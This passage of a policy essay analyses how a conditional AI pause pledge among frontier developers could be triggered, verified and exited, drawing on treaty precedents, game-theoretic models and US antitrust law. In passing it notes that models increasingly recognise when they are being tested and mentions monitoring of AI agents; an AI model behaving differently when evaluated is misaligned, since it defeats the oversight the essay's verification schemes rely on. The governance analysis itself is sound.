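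The last two conditions concern different countries. Liberia and Panama register huge numbers of ships and scrap hardly any, while Bangladesh scrapped millions of tonnes a year but registered few ships. Neither group alone could bring the convention into force. That was sensible, because rules for shipowners are of little use if the convention doesn't cover the scrapyards. An AI pledge might similarly need both the developers and the cloud companies that rent them chips to join.

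A new ratification can make the recycling condition harder to meet. Ratifiers with 40% of the world's fleet need recycling volume equal to 1.2% of world tonnage. If a large flag state with no recycling yards joins and raises the fleet share to 60%, the requirement rises to 1.8%. Any trigger that uses a ratio between signatories can have this problem, so drafters should check that no additional signature makes the condition harder to meet.

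Bangladesh and Liberia both ratified the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling on 26 June 2023. Liberia's ships raised the fleet share to about 46%, and Bangladesh's yards helped bring the recycling volume to about 3.3%. After a required two-year delay, the convention entered into force on 26 June 2025, sixteen years after its adoption. By then, many of the yards it was written for had closed or changed hands.

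### Low counts without the main powers

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, could enter into force once any 40 states had ratified it. The states that wanted the ban had left the Conference on Disarmament, where a single objector can block a text, and negotiated separately. Burkina Faso became the fortieth state to ratify in September 1998, and the treaty took effect the following March, about seventeen months after its adoption. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

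The Mine Ban Treaty has achieved a lot without the countries that stayed out. More than 160 countries joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. A low threshold for entry into force suits mine clearance because a country that clears its own fields protects its own farmers, whatever Russia does. It suits military security less well, because a ban can leave members more exposed to a hostile neighbor that hasn't joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and had left the treaty by February 2026.

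The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, used the same approach with a threshold of 50 ratifications. It entered into force in January 2021, and no nuclear-armed state belongs to it. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* compares how fast states ratified the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction during their first ten years. About three and a half years after opening for signature, the nuclear weapons ban had fewer ratifications than the others had at the same age, including the test ban. The test ban is still not in force because it requires ratification by every state on a list, while the weapons ban needed only 50 ratifications from any states.

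Which outcome is better depends on the rule's purpose. The nuclear weapons ban is binding law, but only among countries with no nuclear weapons to give up. The nuclear test ban has not entered into force, so it binds nobody as a treaty, but it would cover the countries that have the weapons if it took effect. An AI pause pledge that three minor developers could trigger would resemble the weapons ban, because it could take effect without the leading companies, which create most of the danger.

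The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combined the two rules and worked fairly well. It required ratification by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union, plus any 40 other states, and took effect in March 1970, about 20 months after it opened for signature. Two other nuclear powers, France and China, stayed out until 1992. The list of named states was short enough to complete, and all three had drafted or sponsored the treaty and wanted it. This is the nearest precedent for a pledge that requires two or three named leading developers plus a few others of any kind.

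### A threshold that any member can meet

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an agreement among US states about presidential elections. A candidate normally needs a majority of the 538 electoral votes to win, and states mostly award theirs to whoever wins the state. Members of the compact promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once they together hold at least 270, enough to decide the election. Until then, each member keeps its existing system.

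The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is almost a pure assurance contract, because each state enacts the same text as law and gives up nothing until the members together hold 270 electoral votes. The text names no particular states, so any combination with enough votes can bring it into force. Maryland was the first to join, in 2007. After Maine joined in April 2024, the members were 17 states and the District of Columbia, with 209 electoral votes, 61 short of the threshold.

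The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact shows a limit of anonymous thresholds. No single state has a veto, but all the members in 2024 were places where Democrats usually win, and the threshold can't be met without some states whose legislatures see the change as bad for their side. A pause pledge that accepts any four of five developers could have the same trouble if two of the five oppose pausing for similar reasons.

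The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact handles exit more carefully than most treaties. It governs an election only if its members hold a majority of electoral votes on 20 July of that year, so the threshold must be met again for each election. A state that withdraws in the last six months of a president's term remains bound until the next president has taken office. Otherwise, a state could join, see which candidate was ahead, and leave. A pause pledge could copy both rules by setting a fixed date for counting signatories and a short period afterwards when none may withdraw.

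### Thresholds and delay

The table gives the time from adoption to entry into force.

| Agreement | What the clause requires | Adopted | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 parties with two-thirds of consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 | 15 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Any 40 states | September 1997 | March 1999 | 17 months |
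| Nuclear weapons ban | Any 50 states | July 2017 | January 2021 | 3.5 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 CO2 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years |
| Hong Kong Convention | 15 states with 40% of shipping, and enough recycling | May 2009 | June 2025 | 16 years |
| Nuclear test ban | All 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force | 30 years so far |

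The treaty with the strictest rule has the longest delay, but in the middle of the table, stricter rules don't always mean longer delays. The Montreal Protocol required a larger share than Kyoto and took effect much faster. The size of the threshold seems to matter less than whether a country whose participation is needed doesn't want the treaty. These are famous cases, and I would not expect them to be typical of treaties in general.

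Good statistics on how thresholds affect delay are scarce. Carattini and colleagues collected 1,998 environmental treaties but had to exclude 1,411 because important dates, such as those of ratification or entry into force, were missing. They used the rest to map which countries cooperate with which, and did not estimate how thresholds affect delay. They describe a study by Wagner (2016) that models when countries ratified a single treaty, the Montreal Protocol. A reliable estimate would also have to account for negotiators choosing strict thresholds for the most contentious subjects, where delay is likely anyway.

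### Draft treaties to halt AI

Several people have written treaties that would stop the development of the most advanced AI, and their entry-into-force terms differ widely.

The simplest clause is in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Members would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it, and each later member would be bound 30 days after it ratified.

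Two countries with no large data centres could therefore bring the treaty into force without affecting frontier AI development. Early entry into force would still be useful, because it would create annual conferences and oblige members to negotiate an enforcement agency, which larger countries might join later. But if the US ratified second, after a country with no AI industry, the US would be bound within 60 days while China continued development. Rival governments that understood this would each wait for the other to ratify first.

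The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has drafted a longer treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It uses the same limit of 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the level that about 30 models had passed by 2025, and also restricts research. None of the fifteen articles described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets a number of ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect. The draft is an agreement between the US and China that other countries join later, and according to its notes, any workable agreement needs both. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a treaty negotiated by only those two would take effect when both had agreed to be bound.

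That amounts to a named list of two states, the United States and China. Either can block the treaty from entering into force and, because its Executive Council acts by consensus, can also block most later decisions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft, explain why they start with these two in a shorter published version. They estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a US–China pact without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years, perhaps four times as long, before someone else did.

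For other countries, MIRI relies on pressure and benefits, much like the Montreal Protocol. An earlier version of its treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would deny outsiders access to AI chips. The later version allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities building superintelligence. In a separate post, MIRI argues that a halt can work without worldwide adoption if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible for countries that import all their chips, but it would not work against China, which makes some of its own, so China has to be a founding member.

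Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which is mostly about how such a treaty would end, assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed and that some weaker AI powers have not. NATO has 32 members, so the starting group is 33 countries, close to the size of the test ban's list. The assumption doesn't imply that the treaty needs all 33 to enter into force. Requiring all of them would be unwise after the experience of the test ban, and most NATO members have no frontier developer.

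The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty but doesn't require any halt to AI development. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reported that it would take effect three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by the Council's member states. This threshold is low and doesn't depend on which countries build AI. Even so, the process took time. In June 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed the European Union's ratification, dated 15 May, without a date of entry into force. The EU isn't a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

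### Where the comparison with companies fails

There are about 195 states and perhaps ten frontier developers, and a requirement that every listed party join is harder to meet when the list is longer. If each of the 44 states that must ratify the test ban had been 98% likely to do so, independently of the others, all of them would have ratified only 41% of the time. Five companies with the same odds would all sign 90% of the time. The failure of a 44-name list is therefore weak evidence against a list of five. Kyoto is a better warning, because its trouble came from one or two parties with large weights, and an AI pledge would have parties like that.

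Companies can also move faster than governments, since a board can approve a pledge in a week without a vote in a legislature. The Paris Agreement, the quickest treaty in the table, took eleven months to enter into force, longer than American developers' lead of about seven months over Chinese ones. But much of a treaty's delay comes from building the means to check compliance, which faster signatures would not speed up. MIRI suggests that governments start gathering intelligence before their agreement takes effect, to estimate how much computing power each side has. The test ban's monitoring network is the model for this, and its supporters built it with no guarantee that the treaty would ever come into force.

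States can make their treaties work by banning trade with outsiders, taxing their own firms or passing laws that bind everyone on their territory. Companies have none of that authority, and they could face legal action if they jointly refused to sell chips or cloud services to a competitor. A pledge among companies would therefore have a participation threshold like the Montreal Protocol's but no similar pressure on outsiders, unless a government supplied it.

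In one respect, AI developers are better placed than governments to keep their promises, because a developer can stop its own training run. A government that promises to cut emissions depends on millions of drivers and thousands of factories it doesn't directly control. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew.

Treaties and pledges also differ in what signatories may do before entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join. This duty is vague, and governments seldom enforce it. A company that signs a conditional pledge has no comparable duty unless the pledge creates one, so it could start its largest training run before the pledge takes effect.

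Governments have also rushed to finish tests before a ban. France carried out six nuclear tests between September 1995 and January 1996 and then stopped for good. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, weeks before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. Both countries had the test data they wanted by then, and they signed the treaty as soon as it opened.

An AI developer would have at least as strong a temptation, since a model finished the day before a pause could be sold throughout it. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by counting any further training of a model that already exists when the agreement takes effect as post-training, which has a limit ten times lower. A company could still rush to finish a model, but it couldn't improve it much afterwards. A pause pledge might go further and bar each signatory, from the day it signs, from beginning any training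 run larger than its last one until the trigger is met or the pledge expires. A few companies might decline to sign because of this immediate restriction, but signing would be better evidence that the others meant to keep the pledge.

After a treaty enters into force, a party generally can't leave without the others' consent if there is no exit clause, except in narrow circumstances. One is an unforeseen, fundamental change that transforms the parties' remaining obligations. Finke suggests that a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members might qualify. Among companies, that is the most predictable development during a pause, so a pledge should settle in advance how to handle it. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, since no one could force them to. Companies depend on reputation too, but they can also go bankrupt,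 replace their chief executives or change owners, and treaty drafters seldom have to plan for a change of owner.

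## Starting, checking and ending a triggered pause

A treaty takes effect once its depositary has counted enough ratifications, so governments can work out the date in advance. A pause pledge could likewise begin once enough rivals have signed. Or it could begin only once enough rivals have stopped work, as the marchers' phrase "does the same" implies and as Anthropic's June statement would require. Signatures are easy to count but are weak evidence of what a company is doing, while a pause that depends on rivals stopping first may never begin.

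### Signatures and conduct

If Developer A promises to pause whenever B has paused, and B promises the same about A, both can keep training forever without breaking their promises. They also keep their promises if both pause, and one of them breaks a promise only if the other pauses alone.

The time needed for checking makes this worse. If inspectors need two weeks to confirm that a company has stopped, the company that goes first gives its rival at least two weeks' advantage, and gets nothing in return if the rival then finds fault with the evidence.

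A signature trigger avoids the problem because a company can sign without stopping. For instance, the pledge could require every signatory to stop at noon on 1 March if a named registrar has declared by 1 February that at least four of the five developers have signed. After the declaration, A's duty to stop doesn't depend on what B does in February. They stop at the same moment, so neither has to go first. The month's notice gives companies time to save their running jobs and inspectors time to get into place.

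The registrar, which could be an accounting firm or a government office, rules on doubtful signatures, such as those with reservations or those from a subsidiary that owns no chips. It gives all the companies the same answer on the same day, and each knows that the others have heard it.

B could still sign and keep training. The drafters can limit the damage by releasing the other companies from the pause if B is proven to be training, rather than making B's conduct a condition for starting it. Companies that find even this too risky could stop in stages, starting no new large runs in the first fortnight and halting existing runs once inspectors have confirmed that step. A company that keeps its word then risks losing only a fortnight at a time, though the full pause starts later.

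### What the pledge has to define

Inspectors can't confirm that a company has paused unless the pledge defines a pause. Ideally, the pledge would ban dangerous development directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls that intractable for now, because people understand the dangers of AI systems too poorly, and settles for checking that chips aren't doing large training runs. This method excludes chips that couldn't support such a run, such as those in personal computers, and checks the rest. A pledge based on it needs a limit on the size of training runs, and a rule for companies that split one run into several or resume training an old model.

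A pledge also needs a rule for using new models inside the company. A developer could finish a model the day before the pause and then use it to design the next one. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that its pace had hardly changed, but its unreleased models rule that out. A pledge that covered only training and release could therefore miss much of the speed-up that METR found.

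Small experiments are the hardest to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, each needed less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 200,000 times the computing power of eight H100s. Scher considers such small experiments effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so researchers eventually have to test them on many chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

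| Activity | What the text must settle | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | The size limit, and whether split or resumed runs count | A good deal, in data centres they know about |
| New models used inside the company | Which models, and for what work | Little without access to logs and staff |
| Small experiments | Whether to ban them, register them or allow them | Almost nothing |

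Openly allowing small experiments would be sensible, because a ban that nobody can check mainly penalizes the companies that obey it. The drawback is that every company would end the pause with a stock of untested ideas.

### What evaluators and records can confirm

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September are the obvious people to check a pause. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mostly discusses how evaluators could judge the safety of a company's own use of AI, but says that evaluators could later check pacing commitments too.

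The two assessments so far were much smaller than a pause would require. One METR researcher spent three weeks in March 2026 testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. To check a pause, evaluators would have to establish every day for months that the paused work wasn't happening.

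Evaluators with full access to a company's known data centres could probably establish that none of them was running a large training job, but they would be less sure about anything else. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see, that scheduled visits give a company time to prepare, and that evaluators depend on the company to report many events. The researchers recommend a continuous presence, like that of the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and detailed public reports at least quarterly. Quarterly reports would come too late when developers are only a few months apart in progress, so a pause would also need a short statement every week or so.

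Records of computing power are less intrusive and give weaker evidence. Software can use power draw and memory traffic to help tell training from serving customers, but Scher doubts that it could easily tell a banned experiment from a permitted one. Inspectors could also ask for meeting notes, code changes and job records and compare them with the products a company releases, or test the company's models for improvements that the declared work doesn't explain. Scher treats an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can predict well how a given amount of computing power or data changes a model's abilities, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

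None of these methods rules out undeclared chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to look for them, including infrared satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites. It also notes that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small clusters. The problem is easier for a pledge among well-known companies than for a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so their records could be checked against those of cloud companies. A company that secretly kept training would also need many employees to keep quiet. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

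Rivals will also want to see the evidence, but the company won't want to show it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a post in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made METR's November review of the company harder for others to check. He defended the redactions partly on the grounds that the details could have helped competitors go faster. Inspectors could avoid some of this conflict by answering narrow questions that all the signatories had agreed on in advance, such as whether a company had run any job above the limit that week. The answers would reveal almost nothing about how the company builds its models.

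### Two firms and a safety threshold

Good inspection helps only if companies would rather keep the pledge than break it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full-speed race). A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

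There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how far the leader is past the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, which is slower than racing but doesn't require a halt. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a joint race from the threshold worth the same to the firms as the race they actually face.

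They compare it with two cutoffs. The first is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. The second is (1 − g)α, the profit growth that a firm gives up while it paces and its rival keeps racing. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
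| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Both firms do better racing together than pacing together |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Both prefer joint pacing, but slowing down alone doesn't pay |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races |

At an effective hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 0.40 to each of two tied firms, measured against its current rate of profit, and joint racing is worth 0.345, so both would gain about 16% by pacing together. But if the rival always races, a firm with a slight lead gets only 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again, so it keeps racing.

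Fudenberg and Koh don't model a pledge, so its effects here are inferred. A pledge could matter mainly between the two cutoffs, where both firms want to pace and may race only because each expects the other to. A signature trigger with a common start date could change both expectations on the same day. Below the lower cutoff, neither firm wants joint pacing, and a sincere signature would be a mistake. Above the upper cutoff, universal racing isn't stable anyway, so a pledge could do little more than settle the timing and reassure nervous boards.

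Once both firms are pacing in the middle range, the threat of a race can keep them there. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works if each firm paces as long as both have always paced and races forever once either stops pacing. This requires joint pacing to beat joint racing at every level of capability the firms will reach. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

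If companies sign late, when the leader is already far above the threshold, the lost growth and continued danger outweigh the benefit of waiting for safety to catch up. Firms then race even under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy.

### Capabilities that rivals can't see

In the basic model, the firms always know each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide a new capability until deploying it, which happens after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks its promise can race for the whole lag before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead it gains.

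In the middle range, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is short enough. With the same profit figures and a constant hazard, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. So the less dangerous the companies think racing is, the faster they need to learn what their rivals have built. Pacing is sustainable with any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and unsustainable even with a very short lag if it is below the lower one.

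Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the lag, since an evaluator can report a new internal model long before its release. The evaluator has to report it to the other signatories, because a confidential note to the company's own board would not shorten the lag.

### A pause that gets harder to protect

Even a pause that everybody respects becomes more fragile over time, because companies keep installing chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies this with two countries instead of the labs in Gan's earlier model. The follower starts six months behind. Diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress, and its own research supplies the rest. If the leader halts, diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

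If both countries pause and comply, the gap between them stays the same, but computing power doubles every six months, roughly the pace at which OpenAI's grew in 2025. In Gan's model, this doubles research capacity every year. A follower that secretly resumes work in month 24 therefore has four times the research capacity it had at the start and catches up in 5.74 months.

To see when this ruins the agreement, Gan adds inspectors who have some chance each month of discovering a secret advance. Each country gets 2.5 before inspection costs if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and draws level undetected, and 1 if both race. A 32% chance of catching the cheat in time is enough to deter it, because cheating then yields about 2.5 on average (a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1). As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that 32% chance, and each country will pay for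 them only while it still ends up with more than the 1 it would get if both raced.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret advance needs to catch up | Payoff from complying, after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The payoff falls to 1 just before month 19, and after that both countries would refuse to pay. Halving the cost of inspection moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable, the date moves to month 25.5.

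Gan chose the payoffs and the inspection cost himself, so month 19 means little as a forecast. His finding that the available time shrinks is more reliable, because it held in every variation he tried that had any time to begin with. He also assumes that drawing level with a paused leader is a decisive victory, but in his simulation the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, because it restarts on schedule and does research much faster. Even with enough inspection to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much inspection, far more than either country would pay for.

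The results are less encouraging for companies than for countries. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. No agreement between such rivals can start at Gan's standard inspection cost, but one can at half that cost. The leading American developers are less than six months apart, so a pledge among them would depend heavily on inspection being cheap and quick. Gan's model also implies that the catch-up time would stop shrinking if the signatories' research computing power stopped growing. A limit on new chips would stop that growth, but companies with data centres under construction would probably resist it more than the pause itself.

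### States that choose once

In a May 2026 preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a similar division for governments. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for safety. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hits both. A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest case a safe loss is worth 0. The harm to each state from a catastrophe is C, which can be more than 1.

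For two equally capable states in that harshest case, with moderate uncertainty about who would win, Roussel and colleagues' formulas make racing the only stable outcome when C is below about 0.76. When C is above about 2.16, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, it is stable for both states to pause and also for both to race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Trust because the states need to trust each other. This is the same problem as A's and B's circular promises, but it comes from what the states want rather than from careless wording.

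A fourth case, called Subversion, can arise if one state is well ahead. The leader fears catastrophe enough to pause regardless, and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. A participation trigger doesn't help much here. The leader's threat to resume unless the laggard signs isn't believable, because the leader would rather pause anyway.

The two models differ on the cases where only racing is stable. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the firms prefer the race, while in Roussel and colleagues', both states would be better off if both paused, since neither's chance of winning would fall and the risk of catastrophe would disappear. They race because they choose once and can't react to each other. A pledge could help states like these, but only if someone punished violations severely enough. So with enforcement, a pledge might be useful over a wider range than Fudenberg and Koh's middle region.

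Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments now see loss of control as more harmful than they once did, citing opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence for a moratorium, because a government gives up very little by holding a summit. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates. Their model has only two states and a single decision, so it can't show whether a moratorium would last.

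### Ways out of a pause

A pledge that lapses when membership falls below the threshold deters signatories from leaving only if membership is exactly at the threshold. With five signatories and a threshold of four, the first to leave can free ride while the other four stay bound, so every company wants to leave first. A lapse rule also lets a hostile company join as the fourth signatory and end the pause by leaving on the day its next training run is ready.

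A notice period gives the other signatories time to restart before a company that leaves gets ahead. In Gan's model, a one-month delay in restarting moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, so the notice period should be at least as long as the slowest signatory needs to get its chips running again. Notice restrains only companies that leave openly, and it can be hard to enforce even on them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and in January 2003 announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

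A fixed term can protect the signatories without inspectors if the pause ends before a developer advancing in secret could catch up with the leader. By Gan's formula, a developer three months behind with equal computing power would need about 2.6 months to catch up, so a two-month pause would be short enough. It wouldn't protect two companies that are exactly level, since either could pull ahead at once by cheating. Short terms also weaken deterrence, because near the end the threat to resume deters nobody when the others are about to resume anyway. Everyone spends the last weeks preparing the largest run that the new chips allow.

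### The naval escalator clause

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but rejected these limits, mainly because Italy demanded equality with France. Under Article 21, known as the escalator clause, Britain, the United States or Japan could exceed its limits without leaving the treaty if it judged that building by a navy not bound by these limits threatened its security. It had to tell the other two how much more it wanted and why, and they could then expand in proportion.

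Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap. By then the wider system was ending. Japan had given notice in 1934 that it would leave the older Washington Naval Treaty, and it walked out of talks on new limits in January 1936. The 1930 limits expired at the end of 1936.

In March 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which had its own escalator clauses. It capped battleship guns at 14 inches, rising to 16 if Japan or Italy had not accepted the cap by April 1937. Japan refused. The United States put 16-inch guns on its next battleships, but Britain kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered to avoid delay. In 1938, after Japan declined to say whether it was building battleships above the treaty's 35,000-ton limit, the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had already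 started work on the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons.

The clauses let three governments adjust to an outsider one step at a time without dropping every limit among themselves. The clauses couldn't bring Japan back, and the relief came late and was too small because the signatories didn't know what Japan was building. The 1938 decision treated a refusal to answer as grounds for relief, which is a useful rule. Under the same rule in a pause pledge, a signatory that turned inspectors away would count as having resumed.

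An escalator clause for AI could say that if a developer outside the pledge trains a model above the agreed limit, signatories may train up to the same size and no further. The limit would be better stated in computing power than in capability, because developers can plan a run to a given amount of computing power, as a shipyard builds to a given tonnage, but can't train a model to a given test score with much precision. The clause would also need a body to judge whether the outsider's run had exceeded the limit, since Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty left that kind of judgment to the government that wanted more ships.

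### How easy leaving should be

Few companies would sign a pledge that didn't let them resume once a rival cheated. But every exit that protects an honest company also gives a reluctant one an excuse to leave. Suppose any accusation releases all five signatories, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly accused in any month. The chance that a false alarm ends the pause within six months is then 45%. A permanent race after any departure, as in Fudenberg and Koh, is the strongest possible deterrent, but in practice it would also be the most harmful response to a mistake.

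A two-step exit would reduce this risk. After a credible accusation, signatories could prepare to restart training but not begin it, and inspectors would have perhaps two weeks to confirm or dismiss the accusation. The other signatories could resume training only if the inspectors confirmed a violation or the accused company refused to cooperate. An honest company would lose at most those two weeks. The choice of exit rule matters more for near-equal rivals than for a company with a large lead, which could safely wait a month for better evidence.

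The right to resume also deters cheating only if the company would use it. When Gan replaces the risks he chose with those of his own scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating, so the follower can cheat without setting off a race. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and by about month 10 inspection costs too much. Fudenberg and Koh find the reverse, that greater danger makes restraint easier, because their firms have only profits to lose and nothing like Gan's strategic control to win. Rivals may therefore not believe a company's threat to race if it says publicly that racing would probably kill everyone.

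## Antitrust law and the enforceability of the pledge

A developer may stop training on its own. A promise to stop if its competitors also stop is an offer to them, and if they accept, the result may be an illegal agreement not to compete. The participation trigger therefore creates a legal risk, even though it makes the pledge commercially safe to sign.

### When a conditional promise becomes an agreement

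Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, though courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement, meaning that at least two companies committed themselves to a common plan, but it does not have to be signed. In a 1939 Supreme Court case, the Texas cinema chain Interstate Circuit had sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight, to ask them to restrict what they offered rival cinemas. Each distributor knew that the others had received the request and that the plan depended on nearly all of them going along. They largely did, and the Court held that this was enough to prove an agreement. A public pledge that names five developers and binds once four accept closely resembles that letter, because each developer would know who else had been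 asked and that the plan depended on nearly all of them.

Companies that only watch one another and act alike have not made an agreement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Anthropic's six-week delay in November therefore carries little antitrust risk, since the company asked nothing of its rivals.

An offer can lead to antitrust enforcement even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. On a call with stock analysts, Valassis had described the terms on which it would end a price war and said it would resume the fight if its only rival didn't respond. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, under a statute that doesn't require an agreement. A chief executive makes a similar statement, though about safety instead of prices, by offering to pause training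 if a named rival does and saying when training would resume.

### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without considering their justification. These include output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce, develop or sell. A joint pause fits that description because the signatories agree not to build better products for a while.

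Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such arrangements, expects the choice between the two standards to decide the case. It contrasts an agreement to slow development collectively with one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own development timetable. A court would view the second much more favorably, but it would not commit the companies to pause.

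Developers do have arguments for the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football because teams must agree on some rules to offer the sport at all. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to types of arrangement they have little experience with, and no court has ruled on an AI pause. But the NCAA still lost its case under the rule of reason.

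Safety has been a poor defence. In 1978, a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1990, it condemned a group of Washington trial lawyers who had agreed to take no new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, despite their argument that better pay would get poor defendants better lawyers. Like a pause pledge, their boycott was a joint stoppage that would end when a condition was met. However, the lawyers wanted more money for themselves, while AI companies that paused would be giving up revenue.

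The closest American precedent may be the Justice Department's 1969 suit against the large carmakers, which accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls and settled before trial. The carmakers allegedly slowed the safer technology, whereas a pause would slow the more dangerous one. A judge might find that difference persuasive, but the Sherman Act itself doesn't distinguish between the two.

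### Evaluation-based coordinated pausing

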